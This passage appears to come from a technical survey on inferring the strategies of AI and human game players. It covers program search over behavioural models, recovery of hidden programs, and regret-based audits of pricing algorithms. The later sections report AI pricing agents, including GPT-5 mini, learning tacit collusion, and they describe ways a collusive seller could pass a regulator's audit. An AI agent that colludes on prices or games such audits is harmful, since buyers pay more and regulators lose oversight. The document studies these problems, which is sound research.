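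In the prisoner's dilemma used here, a lone defector earns 2 points and a lone cooperator loses 0.5. Suppose b = 0 and θ = 0.1, so a new player opens with cooperation half the time. If both players cooperate for five rounds, e rises to 0.5 and the player's chance of cooperating at the start of the next game rises to 0.62. If the player opens with defection, earns 2 points from a cooperator and then gets nothing from mutual defection, e falls to −0.2 and the chance falls to 0.45.

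This is reinforcement learning, but it reinforces the opening move with the payoff from the whole game. Later retaliation therefore counts against the defection that provoked it, which solves the problem that action-scoring models have with a tit-for-tat partner.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested the six-parameter model on 161 laboratory sessions with 2,612 participants, predicting cooperation in sessions they had not used for fitting. It did at least as well as both models with more parameters and machine learning methods that are harder to interpret. Letting players learn in every situation, and not just in the first round, did not noticeably improve the predictions. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a rule that stays fixed within each game therefore describes people fairly well too, so keeping one strategy throughout a game does not by itself distinguish a language model from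 a person.

Two people with the same learning rule can also come to behave very differently if one meets cooperators early on and the other meets defectors. The model can thus explain why a sizeable number of people always defect even in games that favour cooperation. A strategy frequency estimate would count these people as a separate type, and so exaggerate how much the players differed at the start.

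A language model that starts each game with an empty history cannot learn across games, so it is more reasonable to assume a fixed strategy for the model than for people. If an agent carries memories from one game to the next, an evaluator should keep the games in order and check whether the agent's opening moves depend on its payoffs in earlier games.

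## Searching for the rule as a computer program

Every method so far starts with rules that a researcher wrote in advance. If the agent's rule is missing, the fit returns the nearest rule on the list. A language model can instead write the candidate rules as short computer programs. The evaluator fits each program's parameters to the action history, keeps the programs that predict best, and has the language model revise them. Programs can combine attractions, forecasts and fixed habits in any way that code allows, so they can express far more rules than EWA or a list of strategies.

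*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. The paper proposes the method as a monitoring tool because it does not rely on a model's own account of its reasoning.

### How the search works

Each program is a function that runs once per round. It takes the player's latest move, the opponent's latest move, the payoff, and some stored numbers from earlier rounds. It returns updated numbers and a score for each possible next move, and a logit rule turns the scores into probabilities. Both EWA and win-stay lose-shift fit this format.

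Wang and colleagues ran the search with AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind. The search starts from a program that gives every move the same score. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a parent program, some earlier programs and their scores, and proposes changes to the parent's code. The system then fits the new program's parameters (at most ten) by maximum likelihood.

Programs compete on two scores. One is held-out likelihood, which the system calculates by fitting the program to half of the games and predicting the other half, then swapping the halves. The other is simplicity, for which the researchers use Halstead effort, a measure of how hard code is to understand. If a program has η₁ distinct operators and η₂ distinct operands, which occur N₁ and N₂ times in total, its effort is

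E = (η₁N₂ / 2η₂) × (N₁ + N₂) log₂(η₁ + η₂).

The rule that moves an attraction q a fraction a of the way towards a payoff r has a Halstead effort of 84 when written as q = q + a(r − q), if brackets don't count, but 99 when written as q = (1 − a)q + ar. Adding a forgetting parameter d to the first version, q = dq + a(r − q), also gives 99. Halstead effort therefore measures how easy the code is to read, which is only loosely related to how flexible the rule is.

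The search produces a frontier of programs, each of which predicts better than every simpler one. From each frontier, Wang and colleagues studied the simplest program whose held-out likelihood was within 0.005 of the best. They ran the search on odd-numbered games and used even-numbered games for the final comparison. They also used the even-numbered games to choose among three runs of the search and to pick the program from each frontier, so the final scores slightly overstate how well the programs predict.

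### Three hundred rounds against fifteen bots

In these games, players gained 3 points for a win, lost 1 for a loss and got nothing for a tie. Two perfectly rational players would choose at random and each win a third of the rounds. The opponents were 15 bots with exploitable strategies. Seven followed a fixed pattern, such as playing whatever would beat their own last move, in 90 per cent of rounds. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves to predict the next one, then played the move that would beat it.

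The human data came from an experiment by Erik Brockbank and Edward Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices in games of 300 rounds. Wang and colleagues had four language models play 20 games against each bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B. They played in November and December 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

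Both Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the bots' patterns sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it handled the growing game history badly. Against the most complex of the seven fixed-pattern bots, neither people nor models did much better than chance. People and GPT OSS 120B also did no better than chance against the next two most complex bots, while the other three models beat them.

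The conditions for people and models differed in two ways that could have affected the comparison. People saw the result of each round as it happened, while the language models were given a written list of every earlier round. The models' prompt also included an instruction to "consider the opponent's strategy" before choosing. A similar instruction changed how GPT-4 played the Battle of the Sexes.

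### The EWA variant and the neural network

A program search is worthwhile only if the programs it finds predict better than existing models. Ordinary EWA would have been too weak a baseline because it can't represent history-dependent strategies, so Wang and colleagues built contextual sophisticated EWA, which keeps a separate set of attractions for each possible history of the last two rounds. With three moves and two players, there are 3⁴ = 81 such histories.

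The model keeps one table of attractions for the player and another for the opponent, and updates both by the usual EWA equations. In each round it looks up the current two-round history and calculates the player's move in three steps:

1. It forecasts the opponent's move as a mixture of two types: an opponent who follows the attractions in its own table, and a sophisticated one who replies to what the player's attractions predict.
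2. It works out the player's best reply to that forecast, with some noise.
3. It mixes this reply with the move that the player's own attractions favour.

Four EWA parameters for each table and two mixing weights make ten parameters, the same as the limit for the programs.

The second benchmark was a recurrent neural network, which processes the game round by round and updates a set of internal numbers with no assigned meaning. Such a network can learn almost any regular pattern if it has enough data, so its score roughly indicates how predictable the player is. A program that scores well below it must be missing some pattern in the player's actions.

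The best programs predicted held-out choices better than the EWA variant for people and for all four language models. They matched the network for people and GPT OSS 120B, and beat it for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1. Wang and colleagues attribute these wins to the network overfitting, so its score was not an upper limit. A program that beats it may still miss patterns that a better network would find.

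The EWA variant was also at a disadvantage. In 300 rounds, a player meets each of the 81 histories fewer than four times on average, and nothing the model learns about one history carries over to another. Most of the winning programs distinguish only nine contexts, so each comes up about 33 times. The programs also share much with EWA, including attractions that decay, updates for moves the player did not take, and a logit choice rule. Comparing them with a version of EWA that remembered only one round would have been a fairer test of whether the search found anything new.

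### What the programs contained

The table describes the program that Wang and colleagues selected for each player, according to its published code. The last row gives the number of entries in each program's table of the opponent's moves, which they call the opponent model.

| | People | GPT OSS 120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractions depend on | own last move, opponent's recent moves | nothing else | both players' last moves | both players' last moves | both players' last moves |
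| Attractions of moves not taken | fade | change in the opposite direction to the move taken | rise for the move that would have won | move towards forgone payoffs | move towards forgone payoffs |
| Record of the opponent's moves | how often it plays each | how often it plays each | what follows each move | what follows each move | what follows each pair of moves |
| Entries in that record | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

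Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemini and GPT-5.1 won more than people because they kept more detailed models of their opponents. The win rates do not fit this explanation neatly. The models beat two bots that people did not, and both bots choose their next move based on the outcome of the last round. One repeats its move after a win, switches to the move that beats its last one after a loss, and switches to the move that loses to its last one after a tie. After playing rock, it may play any of the three moves, depending on what the player did.

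Recording what follows each of the bot's own moves doesn't help find this rule while the player is choosing evenly. It helps once the player is winning steadily, because a bot that keeps losing cycles regularly through rock, paper and scissors. The Gemini and GPT-5.1 programs can find the rule directly because their attractions depend on both players' last moves. These programs also use the forgone payoffs of moves the player did not take, so they get more information from each round. Their advantage may therefore come from forgone payoffs rather than the larger opponent model. An evaluator could test this by deleting each component in turn, refitting the program, and measuring how far the likelihood falls.

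The human program's neglect of forgone payoffs could be a product of how it was fitted. Most people played only one game, so Wang and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everybody, whereas each language-model data set came from a single agent. Wilcox found that pooled fits are biased in the same direction as the difference between the human and language-model programs. Wang and colleagues accept that their human program describes average behaviour and that expert players would probably model their opponents in more detail.

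### Programs that fit almost equally well

Many programs on each frontier had similar held-out likelihoods. The tolerance of 0.005 makes little difference to predicting the next move, but the difference adds up over many moves. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the model's choices an average probability of 0.491, compared with one third for random play, and a program that averaged 0.486 would be about as useful for predicting the next move. Over one game, however, the better program would give the full record of choices about 20 times the probability. Over the 45,000 choices in the even-numbered games, the gap in log-likelihood would be about 460. By the usual statistical standards, the selected program could be decisively worse than the best one, which is probably wrong too. The selection rule favors a readable approximation, which is reasonable as long as readers don't treat the details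 of the code as facts about the agent.

Wang and colleagues compared the players by refitting each program's parameters to every other player's choices, which tests whether the program's structure suits another player. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 were nearly interchangeable. Within this group, the reported loss from using another player's program was zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.005 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.017 for GPT-5.1. The human program predicted every language model worse than the model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted people worse than the human program did. This comparison is the study's best evidence that people and language models played differently, because it does not depend on interpreting the code.

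It also limits what the code can show about differences within the group. The two Gemini programs differ in several details, such as whether learning speeds depend on the payoff or on the prediction error. If one program can replace the other with almost no loss, these details may reflect the course of the search more than the models.

It is uncertain whether the agent even has an opponent model. Belief learning is still equivalent to EWA with δ = 1 when a player keeps separate attractions for each of the opponent's last moves. The Gemini 2.5 Pro program contains both a forecast and attractions updated using forgone payoffs, but a program with only one of them might predict nearly as well.

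The names in the code add to the confusion, because the language model that wrote the program also chose them. Wang and colleagues write in their summary that all five programs forecast the opponent's next move and favour the best reply. But the human program uses the record of the opponent's moves to weight the attractions, and its code contains no payoff table from which to calculate a reply. They also write that the Gemini 2.5 Flash program tends to repeat the last move, but its code can only push the player away from its last move. To find out what a program does, an evaluator should run it on chosen histories and look at the probabilities.

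To find out whether their selected programs were typical, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise every program on the frontiers for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all the programs updated values from rewards, and most of those that fitted well had some kind of opponent model. But the programs are not independent pieces of evidence, because the search builds new programs from old ones and its prompt asked for "models of human behavior" from an expert in behavioural game theory. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also warns that searches of this kind inherit biases from the language model's training data. Opponent models may appear often in the programs partly because the literature contains so many of them.

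Many different models can perform about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) produced an extreme case by training several policies to imitate the same expert and verifying that they behaved identically in the task, even though they differed internally. No amount of play in that task could show which of these policies an agent was using.

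Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses that have passed a test of prediction, and do not claim to have found the true mechanism. They suggest looking inside the models for matching computations. Their other checks on the programs are fairly weak. In one, they replayed the recorded games, drew a move from the program in each round, and found that these moves would have won about as often as the real ones. But the program had the agent's real history before each move, so letting it play the bots by itself would be a harder test, and easy to run.

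In another check, they multiplied the payoffs by ten, and the likelihood of the Gemini 2.5 Flash program fell from 0.491 to 0.462. This drop is nearly six times their tolerance for treating two programs as equally good, though they call it relatively minor. The reason for it is unclear. The published prompt reports wins, ties and losses without any points, and the program contains constants that suit the original payoffs.

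### Recovering programs that somebody has hidden

Nobody knows the true rule behind Gemini's play, so nobody can say how close these programs came to it. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) is a test in which the hidden rule is itself a program. It uses 75 programs that language models wrote for tournaments in five games: BattleSnake, Halite, poker, RoboCode and RobotRumble. These were the 15 strongest from a pool of 40 in each game, and they are 29 to 443 lines long.

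A language model then acts as the investigator for five rounds. In each round, it sees the hidden program play 20 opponents from the pool. It may also write up to five opponents of its own, called probes, to draw out particular behaviour. It has 30 steps per round to read records, test ideas and edit its own version of the hidden program.

The score compares the two programs' actions in situations that the hidden program reached in other games. In BattleSnake, where a snake moves in one of four directions, the distance is the share of moves that differ. In poker, the distance also depends on how much the actions differ. For a player with 1,000 chips, raising by 90 when the hidden program raises by 100 gives a distance of about 0.015, while folding gives 1. The main result is the share of the initial distance that the investigator closes. If the starting program is wrong half the time and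 the best revision is wrong 15 per cent of the time, the investigator has closed 70 per cent of the distance.

With the same simple set of tools, GPT-5 closed 72 per cent of the distance on average and GPT-oss-120b closed 34 per cent. GPT-5.5 reached 83 per cent with better tools and more reasoning. In the best case Rahmani and colleagues report, an investigator completely recovered only seven of the 75 programs, closing at least 99 per cent of the distance for each. Stronger players were no harder to work out than weaker ones.

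These figures use each investigator's best version from the five rounds. Depending on the investigator, the final version was worse than an earlier one for between 16 and 55 per cent of the hidden programs. An evaluator would need to set aside some records to detect this and return to the earlier version. Revision was still better than writing several programs and picking one. When GPT-5 wrote five separate candidates from one round of observation and a formula chose among them, its average distance was 0.23, compared with 0.15 for the full procedure.

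### Whether probing helped

The automaton theory described earlier gives strong reason to expect that choosing the opponent would help. Rahmani and colleagues tested this by running four investigators with and without probes. The table, calculated from their published averages, shows how much probing reduced the distance to the hidden program. Negative numbers mean the investigator did worse with probes.

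| Investigator | BattleSnake | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

They report an improvement in 16 of the 20 cases, although their rounded averages show that five got worse. The mean gain was 0.013 with a standard deviation of 0.046, so its standard error is about 0.010 and the gain could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the gain came from DeepSeek v4 Pro, while gains and losses almost cancelled out for the other three investigators.

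The quality of the probes explains part of this. GPT-5 wrote a cautious BattleSnake opponent that would survive long enough to put the hidden program in many different situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing. Some probes also failed to run, and writing them took steps the investigator could have used to work on its own program.

The design of the test also leaves probing little room to help. An investigator without probes already sees 20 varied opponents in each round, which is far more informative than 50 rounds against a steady cooperator. And the score covers only situations that arise against opponents from the same pool, so using a probe to discover a hidden program's response to some other situation would not raise the score. The weak average result is therefore not a good reason to skip probing, and an evaluator who worries about rare behaviour needs a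 test that includes the rare situations.

Rahmani and colleagues also tested whether the recovered programs were useful by giving a language model its opponent's recovered code and having it write a program to beat that opponent. The model's programs won more often than those it wrote without the code, but less often than those it wrote with the opponent's real code. This held for all five language models tested, and the weaker ones gained most. The experiment used only the five best-recovered programs in each of four games, so the result may not hold for typical reconstructions.

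Results also varied between runs, most of all in Halite. Gemma 4 31B attempted every hidden program five times. In poker and BattleSnake, the same programs tended to be hard each time, with consistency scores of 0.85 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. In Halite, the score was 0.07, so a single attempt gave almost no information about whether a particular program was hard to recover.

These success rates probably overstate how well the method would work on language models. The hidden rules were fixed programs written by language models, and the investigators were also language models, looking for such programs. As far as anyone knows, a language model that plays a game directly has no short program behind its moves. It may also choose at random or change its behaviour in response to a probe, which the hidden programs did not do. Rahmani and colleagues add that different programs can behave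 almost identically, so even a program that matches the observed behaviour almost perfectly may have the wrong code.

### Good scores from bad programs

A program search can also unintentionally find programs that make predictions using data they should not have. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, searched for programs that predict people's choices in planning, learning and memory tasks. Their system, DisCo, rejects invalid programs before fitting them. A valid program must always give the same output for the same input, must not use the choice it is supposed to predict, and must not change its earlier predictions when later data change. DisCo also bans negative positions in lists, because position −1 in Python is the last item. Without this ban, a program that looked one round back from the first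 round would read the result of the final round.

The researchers then ran the search without these checks or a separate step that removes redundant parameters. They scored programs by the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better. In the planning task, starting from a simple reinforcement model, the full system averaged 221 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2. The reduced system averaged 158, with a standard deviation of 66. Its average was better, but about 18 per cent of the programs it accepted gave inconsistent outputs, and 2.5 per cent used the choice they were predicting.

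Kwon and colleagues found similar faults in an earlier system, GeCCo, which produced a valid final program in only three of five runs on each task. GeCCo lets the language model edit the code that calculates the likelihood, so the final program can contain errors in that calculation. The format that Wang and colleagues used avoids the worst of these errors because their programs receive only past rounds and separate code does the scoring.

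A program can pass the checks without making sense. In the planning task, a first choice leads to one of two states, where the player chooses between two actions. The best program that DisCo found without a starting model stores two numbers for the second stage. It uses them as the values of the two actions when predicting the second choice, but as the values of the two states when updating the first, although actions and states are different things that both happen to be labeled 0 and 1. All five runs without a starting model still scored better than the standard model that combines habit with planning (229 to 249 against 255, where lower is better).

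The starting point also affected the results. The search did better from an established model in the planning task, but from almost nothing in the learning and memory tasks. An evaluator should therefore run the search from several starting points and see which features appear every time.

Interpreting a program is riskiest when it predicts little better than chance. Xie, Yu and colleagues, in *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*, built AutoBM, in which one language model describes each candidate program in words, term by term, and another turns the description into code. They applied it to 500 games of rock-paper-scissors between people, each 50 rounds long. The best program's average log loss was 1.074, against 1.099 for assuming random play. That corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.342 for the actual move, instead of 0.333. AutoBM still predicted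 best of the eight methods they compared, which included win-stay lose-shift and fictitious play.

The AutoBM model scores a move without forecasting what the opponent will do. It adds a tendency to repeat recent moves, subtracts a penalty for repeating them, and adds a bonus for moves that have recently won. The first two terms have psychological names but work against each other. Suppose the tendency to repeat adds 0.2 for the latest move, and the penalty has a strength of 1 spread over the last five rounds. The penalty then subtracts 0.2, so the two terms cancel and the result is the same as for a player with no habit regarding that move. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that AutoBM sets no limit on the complexity of its models.

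### Choosing between rival programs

When two programs fit equally well, an evaluator can look for a situation in which they predict different behaviour. For example, in the learning task that Kwon and colleagues studied, the standard model explains differences between people with separate learning rates for good and bad results. DisCo found a program with one learning rate, in which the values of unchosen options fade. Only this program predicts that people will be slower to return to an option the longer they have left it alone. An evaluator could make the same comparison for the language models that seemed to learn more from good news than from bad.

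Some systems now choose such experiments automatically. *ATLAS* (2026) studies simulated reinforcement learners in bandit tasks. It generates a set of candidate models, designs the task on which their predictions disagree most, runs it, and uses the new data to generate better candidates. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) did something similar with people, using a system that designed experiments and ran them online.

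Prystawski and colleagues first tested whether their system could recover a known rule. They removed one established theory from its starting set and simulated answers from that theory. The programs the system wrote came closer to the missing theory than any remaining theory did. The system did even better with invented rules unlike anything in the literature, such as judging a series of coin flips to be more random the more heads it contains. This is some evidence that a language model can find rules it has not read about, although the coin rule is very simple. The best program for real people's judgments of randomness had 17 parameters for the group and six more for each person, while the most complex starting theory had seven in all.

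An evaluator could use the same approach to find out whether an agent tracks what follows each of its opponent's moves, like the Gemini programs, or what follows each pair of moves, like the GPT-5.1 program. A suitable opponent would repeat the cycle rock, rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors. If an agent knows only that the opponent's last move was rock, the next could be rock or paper, but the last two moves always determine the next one. The evaluator should simulate both kinds of program against this opponent before testing the agent, because their attractions also depend on the player's own last move, and they might learn the cycle without tracking pairs of moves.

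## Regret tests on market data, which name no rule

An evaluator who studies pricing or bidding software in a real market usually cannot restart the software or choose its rivals' moves, and often does not know its costs. Researchers who work with such data mostly test the agent's actions for a property that many different rules could produce, most often low regret, instead of trying to identify the rule.

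Regret is how much more the best fixed action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves. The average over T rounds is

R = max_a (1/T) Σ_t [u(a, b_t) − u(a_t, b_t)],

where a_t is the agent's action in round t, b_t is the opponent's, and u is the agent's payoff. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent has 30 points. Defecting every time against the same ten moves would have earned 50, so its average regret is 2 points a round. This figure is the same whether the agent plays tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always cooperate, and the evaluator can calculate it without fitting a model.

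### Inferring what a click is worth

Search engines auction the ad positions next to their results. They see every advertiser's bids, but not how much a click is worth to the advertiser. Economists usually infer this value by assuming the bids are in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that each advertiser has low regret, whatever algorithm sets its bids.

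If a click is worth v, the advertiser's payoff is v times the number of clicks, minus their cost. For any alternative fixed bid, let ΔP be the change in clicks it would have brought and ΔC the change in cost. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if

vΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

for every alternative bid. Suppose a higher bid would have brought four more clicks a day for an extra $12, and a lower bid would have lost four clicks and saved $6. If the advertiser has no regret, a click must be worth between $1.50 and $3. If its regret could be as much as $2 a day, the range widens to between $1 and $3.50.

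Nekipelov and colleagues applied this to a week of data from nine advertising accounts on Microsoft's Bing. They chose accounts whose bids changed often, up to several times an hour, because software probably controlled them. For each advertisement, they picked the value that minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In each account, nearly 30 per cent of advertisements had almost no regret or negative regret. Negative regret is possible because an agent that varies its bids can beat every fixed bid. For the rest, regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 per cent. Advertisers typically bid about 60 per cent of the inferred value.

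Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that, for the advertisements with high regret, the software was still learning how to bid. But the value of a click may also have changed during the week, which would break their assumption that it stays fixed. Because they chose the click value that made regret smallest, the advertisers' real regret may have been higher.

The Bing data could not show whether the inferred values were right. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) tested the method on 120 people whose values they had assigned. Groups of five bid in 1,500 auctions over 25 minutes. In a format where bidding one's true value is always the best choice, the regret method had a typical error of 23.4 per cent, the same as using each person's average bid as the estimate. In a format that search engines commonly use, its error was 25.5 per cent, compared with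 28.9 and 30.6 per cent for two methods that assume equilibrium. Only the difference from 30.6 per cent was statistically significant.

The method did worst for people with low values, who kept bidding too much. Those with the lowest value lost more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the highest lost less than 6 per cent. In the search-engine format, the method's estimate of the lowest value averaged 137 per cent of the true value, because overbidding raised its estimate of what clicks were worth. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between goals and mistakes.

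### Auditing a seller for collusion

A competition regulator can assume that a seller wants profit. It wants to know whether the seller's algorithm is keeping prices above the competitive level, which pricing algorithms can learn to do without exchanging messages. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) treats a seller as non-collusive if its prices are approximately the best replies to the market it faces. When two sellers keep prices high, each could earn more by undercutting the other, so both have regret, like the two cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma.

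Comparing the seller's prices with one fixed price can miss collusion, so the audit uses a stricter measure called calibrated regret, or swap regret:

R_cal = max_σ (1/T) Σ_t [u(σ(p_t), x_t) − u(p_t, x_t)].

Here p_t is the price in round t, and x_t gives the amount the seller would have sold at each possible price. The function σ maps each price to a replacement, which can be the same price, so the comparison can change only some of the seller's prices.

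Hartline and colleagues illustrate the difference between ordinary and calibrated regret with two sellers whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's value for each product is a random number between 0 and 1, and the competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the second seller always charges 0.66. The first seller can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, and earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so the first seller has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned 0.191 by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 while still charging the low-value buyers 0.30, so its calibrated regret is positive.

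To run the audit, the regulator needs a transcript from the seller's algorithm while it is in use. For each round, the transcript lists the price, the quantity sold, and the probability the algorithm assigned to each price it could have chosen. The regulator doesn't need the source code or the rivals' prices.

The transcript does not show how much the seller would have sold at other prices, so the auditor must estimate it. In each round, the auditor divides the quantity sold by the probability that the algorithm would post the price it did, and enters zero for every other price. For example, if an algorithm posts a certain price one time in ten and sells 0.4 units each time, the entry for that price is 4 in one round out of ten and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.4. The 2024 version of the audit therefore requires the algorithm to give every price some minimum probability. The regulator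 also needs a plausible range for the seller's cost, and the seller passes if its estimated regret, plus a margin for error, is low enough for at least one cost in that range.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that the algorithm post each price with a minimum probability. If the algorithm never posts a price, the auditor assumes that the seller would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price the algorithm does post. This is the most the seller could have sold if raising a price never increases sales. If the algorithm never posts a lower price either, the auditor assumes the maximum possible sales. The seller passes only if its regret is low under these assumptions.

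The 2025 paper also strengthens the case for calibrated regret. It constructs a market in which one seller steers another's learning algorithm towards high prices. Both earn more than they would under competition, and in the long run neither has any regret relative to a fixed price. This can't happen if both sellers' calibrated regret falls to zero, because their prices then approach a correlated equilibrium, in which neither seller could gain by replacing any of its prices with another.

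The audit can require an enormous amount of data. Suppose there are 19 possible prices up to 0.95, the algorithm gives each a probability of at least 1 per cent, the regret threshold is 0.01, and the regulator wants 95 per cent confidence. By the formula in both papers, the audit then needs about 640 billion rounds. That many rounds is enough even in the worst case, so fewer may be enough in practice, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

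The audit's result applies to only one run of the algorithm. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller who flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the seller passes the audit, even if the regulator knows about the coin. They argue that observable data alone cannot support a test of the algorithm itself. An evaluator therefore needs more than this audit to learn what an AI agent would do in another run.

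### Retaliation, unknown costs and shared models

Regret is calculated as if the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the agent did. Against tit-for-tat, an agent that cooperates for ten rounds earns 30 points and has a regret of 2 per round. An agent that defects ten times earns only 14 points but has no regret, because cooperating against the same moves (one cooperation and nine defections) would have earned 3. Policy regret instead compares the agent's earnings with what a fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had responded to it. By this measure, the cooperator has no reason to switch to constant defection.

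Hartline and colleagues deliberately leave out retaliation because they regard equilibria that depend on punishing rivals as collusive. They also consider algorithms that minimise policy regret a problem in pricing. That makes sense for a regulator who wants to protect buyers, but an evaluator who wants to know how well an agent plays could mistake successful cooperation for poor learning. Unlike a regulator, who cannot replay a market, an evaluator who can run both agents can replace one with a constant defector, play the game again and measure the other's response.

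Uncertainty about costs can hide collusion. In their 2025 paper, Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers using Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that also takes expected future payoffs into account. The sellers' costs were again 0.1 and 0.2, and after a million rounds they had usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail at its true cost but pass if the auditor allowed for the higher one. This comparison leaves out the audit's margin for error, which would be far larger than any possible regret because these sellers tried unusual prices so rarely. The full audit would therefore fail them at any assumed cost.

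A seller with high regret may just be bad at setting prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the audit identifies both algorithms that make statistical mistakes and algorithms that learn collusive strategies like tit-for-tat. Hartline and colleagues think it reasonable to prohibit both, since good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain. But an evaluator who wants to understand the agent would still have to find out whether it was making mistakes or colluding.

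Auditing sellers or bidders one at a time could miss coordination between them. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider bidders whose bids look competitive individually but tend to rise and fall together. If two bidders independently bid random amounts between 0 and 1, the higher bid averages 2/3. If they always bid the same random amount, it averages only 1/2, so the auctioneer earns less even though neither bidder's own distribution of bids has changed. Honest bidders whose bids are noisy already have some regret, and in the paper's simulations, making the bids move together did not increase it. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this holds in general.

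They also had 20 language models bid in simulated auctions, each under three different prompts. At a low temperature, the unexplained parts of the bids had a correlation of 0.053 for two copies of the same model and practically zero for different models. This correlation would have little effect on revenue. For two otherwise identical bidders with normally distributed noise, it reduces the amount that noise adds to the average winning bid by about 3 per cent.

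Banning every such connection might also interfere with competition. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that in some games, learning algorithms with low calibrated regret inevitably create useful information through how they play. They conclude that laws meant to suppress all implicit communication between pricing algorithms, such as recent ones in California and New York, conflict with competitive learning. However, their proof uses specially constructed games, and they cite work showing that in standard models of price competition, some learning algorithms reach an ordinary Nash equilibrium, where this information has no value.

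### Choosing an agent that colludes

The audit treats high regret as a failure to compete, but a firm might have good reason to deploy an agent with high regret. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) study this choice in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained a large set of pricing policies and grouped them by how well they colluded and how well they withstood exploitation. A firm's strategy combines a type of starting policy with a rule for adapting it during play. The researchers simulated pairs of strategies against each other, then looked for Nash equilibria among them.

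Luo and colleagues measured collusion on a scale from 0 per cent, for competitive profits, to 100 per cent, for monopoly profits. When two Q-learning firms had equal costs, one equilibrium reached about 70 per cent after 10,000 rounds and another about 50 per cent. When one firm had lower costs, it did best by competing, and collusion broke down. Pairs of policies that had trained together exceeded 80 per cent while hardly adapting. Luo and colleagues suggest this could be a sign of coordination before the game.

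The language model strategies differed in the advice and the record of earlier games included with the prompt. The main tests used GPT-5 mini, with four possible prices and 50 rounds. Of six strategies, two formed equilibria with nearly full collusion. One included a history of play against tit-for-tat and advice to predict the other firm's strategy and respond to it. The other included no advice, only a history of play against a Q-learning policy that colluded robustly. Without history or advice, GPT-5 mini set the competitive price unless the game started at high prices. The equilibria hold only among the six strategies, so a strategy outside the six might do better against them.

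Luo and colleagues measure NE-regret, which is how much a firm would lose by choosing a given strategy instead of the equilibrium one. They simulate the whole game for each choice, so the measure includes the opponent's responses. The two collusive language-model strategies have an NE-regret of zero. Yet each firm could have earned more in a typical round by undercutting its rival's high price, so both would probably have high calibrated regret. Failing the audit would then result from a sensible choice by the firm, not from a poor algorithm.

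The transcripts also show that a regret figure is little help in identifying the rule. Most of the language-model strategies resembled grim trigger, but the agent with the tit-for-tat history sometimes restored high prices after a long period of competition by repeatedly offering them until its opponent followed.

### Regret tests and EWA fits

An EWA fit and a regret test start from different assumptions and answer different questions.

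| | EWA fit | Inferring a bidder's value | Collusion audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Actions and payoffs, including forgone payoffs | All bids and the auction's rules | The seller's prices, their probabilities, and sales |
| Main assumptions | The agent follows an EWA rule and wants the listed payoffs | Regret is low and the value of a click is fixed | The cost is fixed and within a known range, and raising a price never increases sales |
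| Result | Parameters, and a probability for each next action | A range of possible values | A pass or fail for one record |

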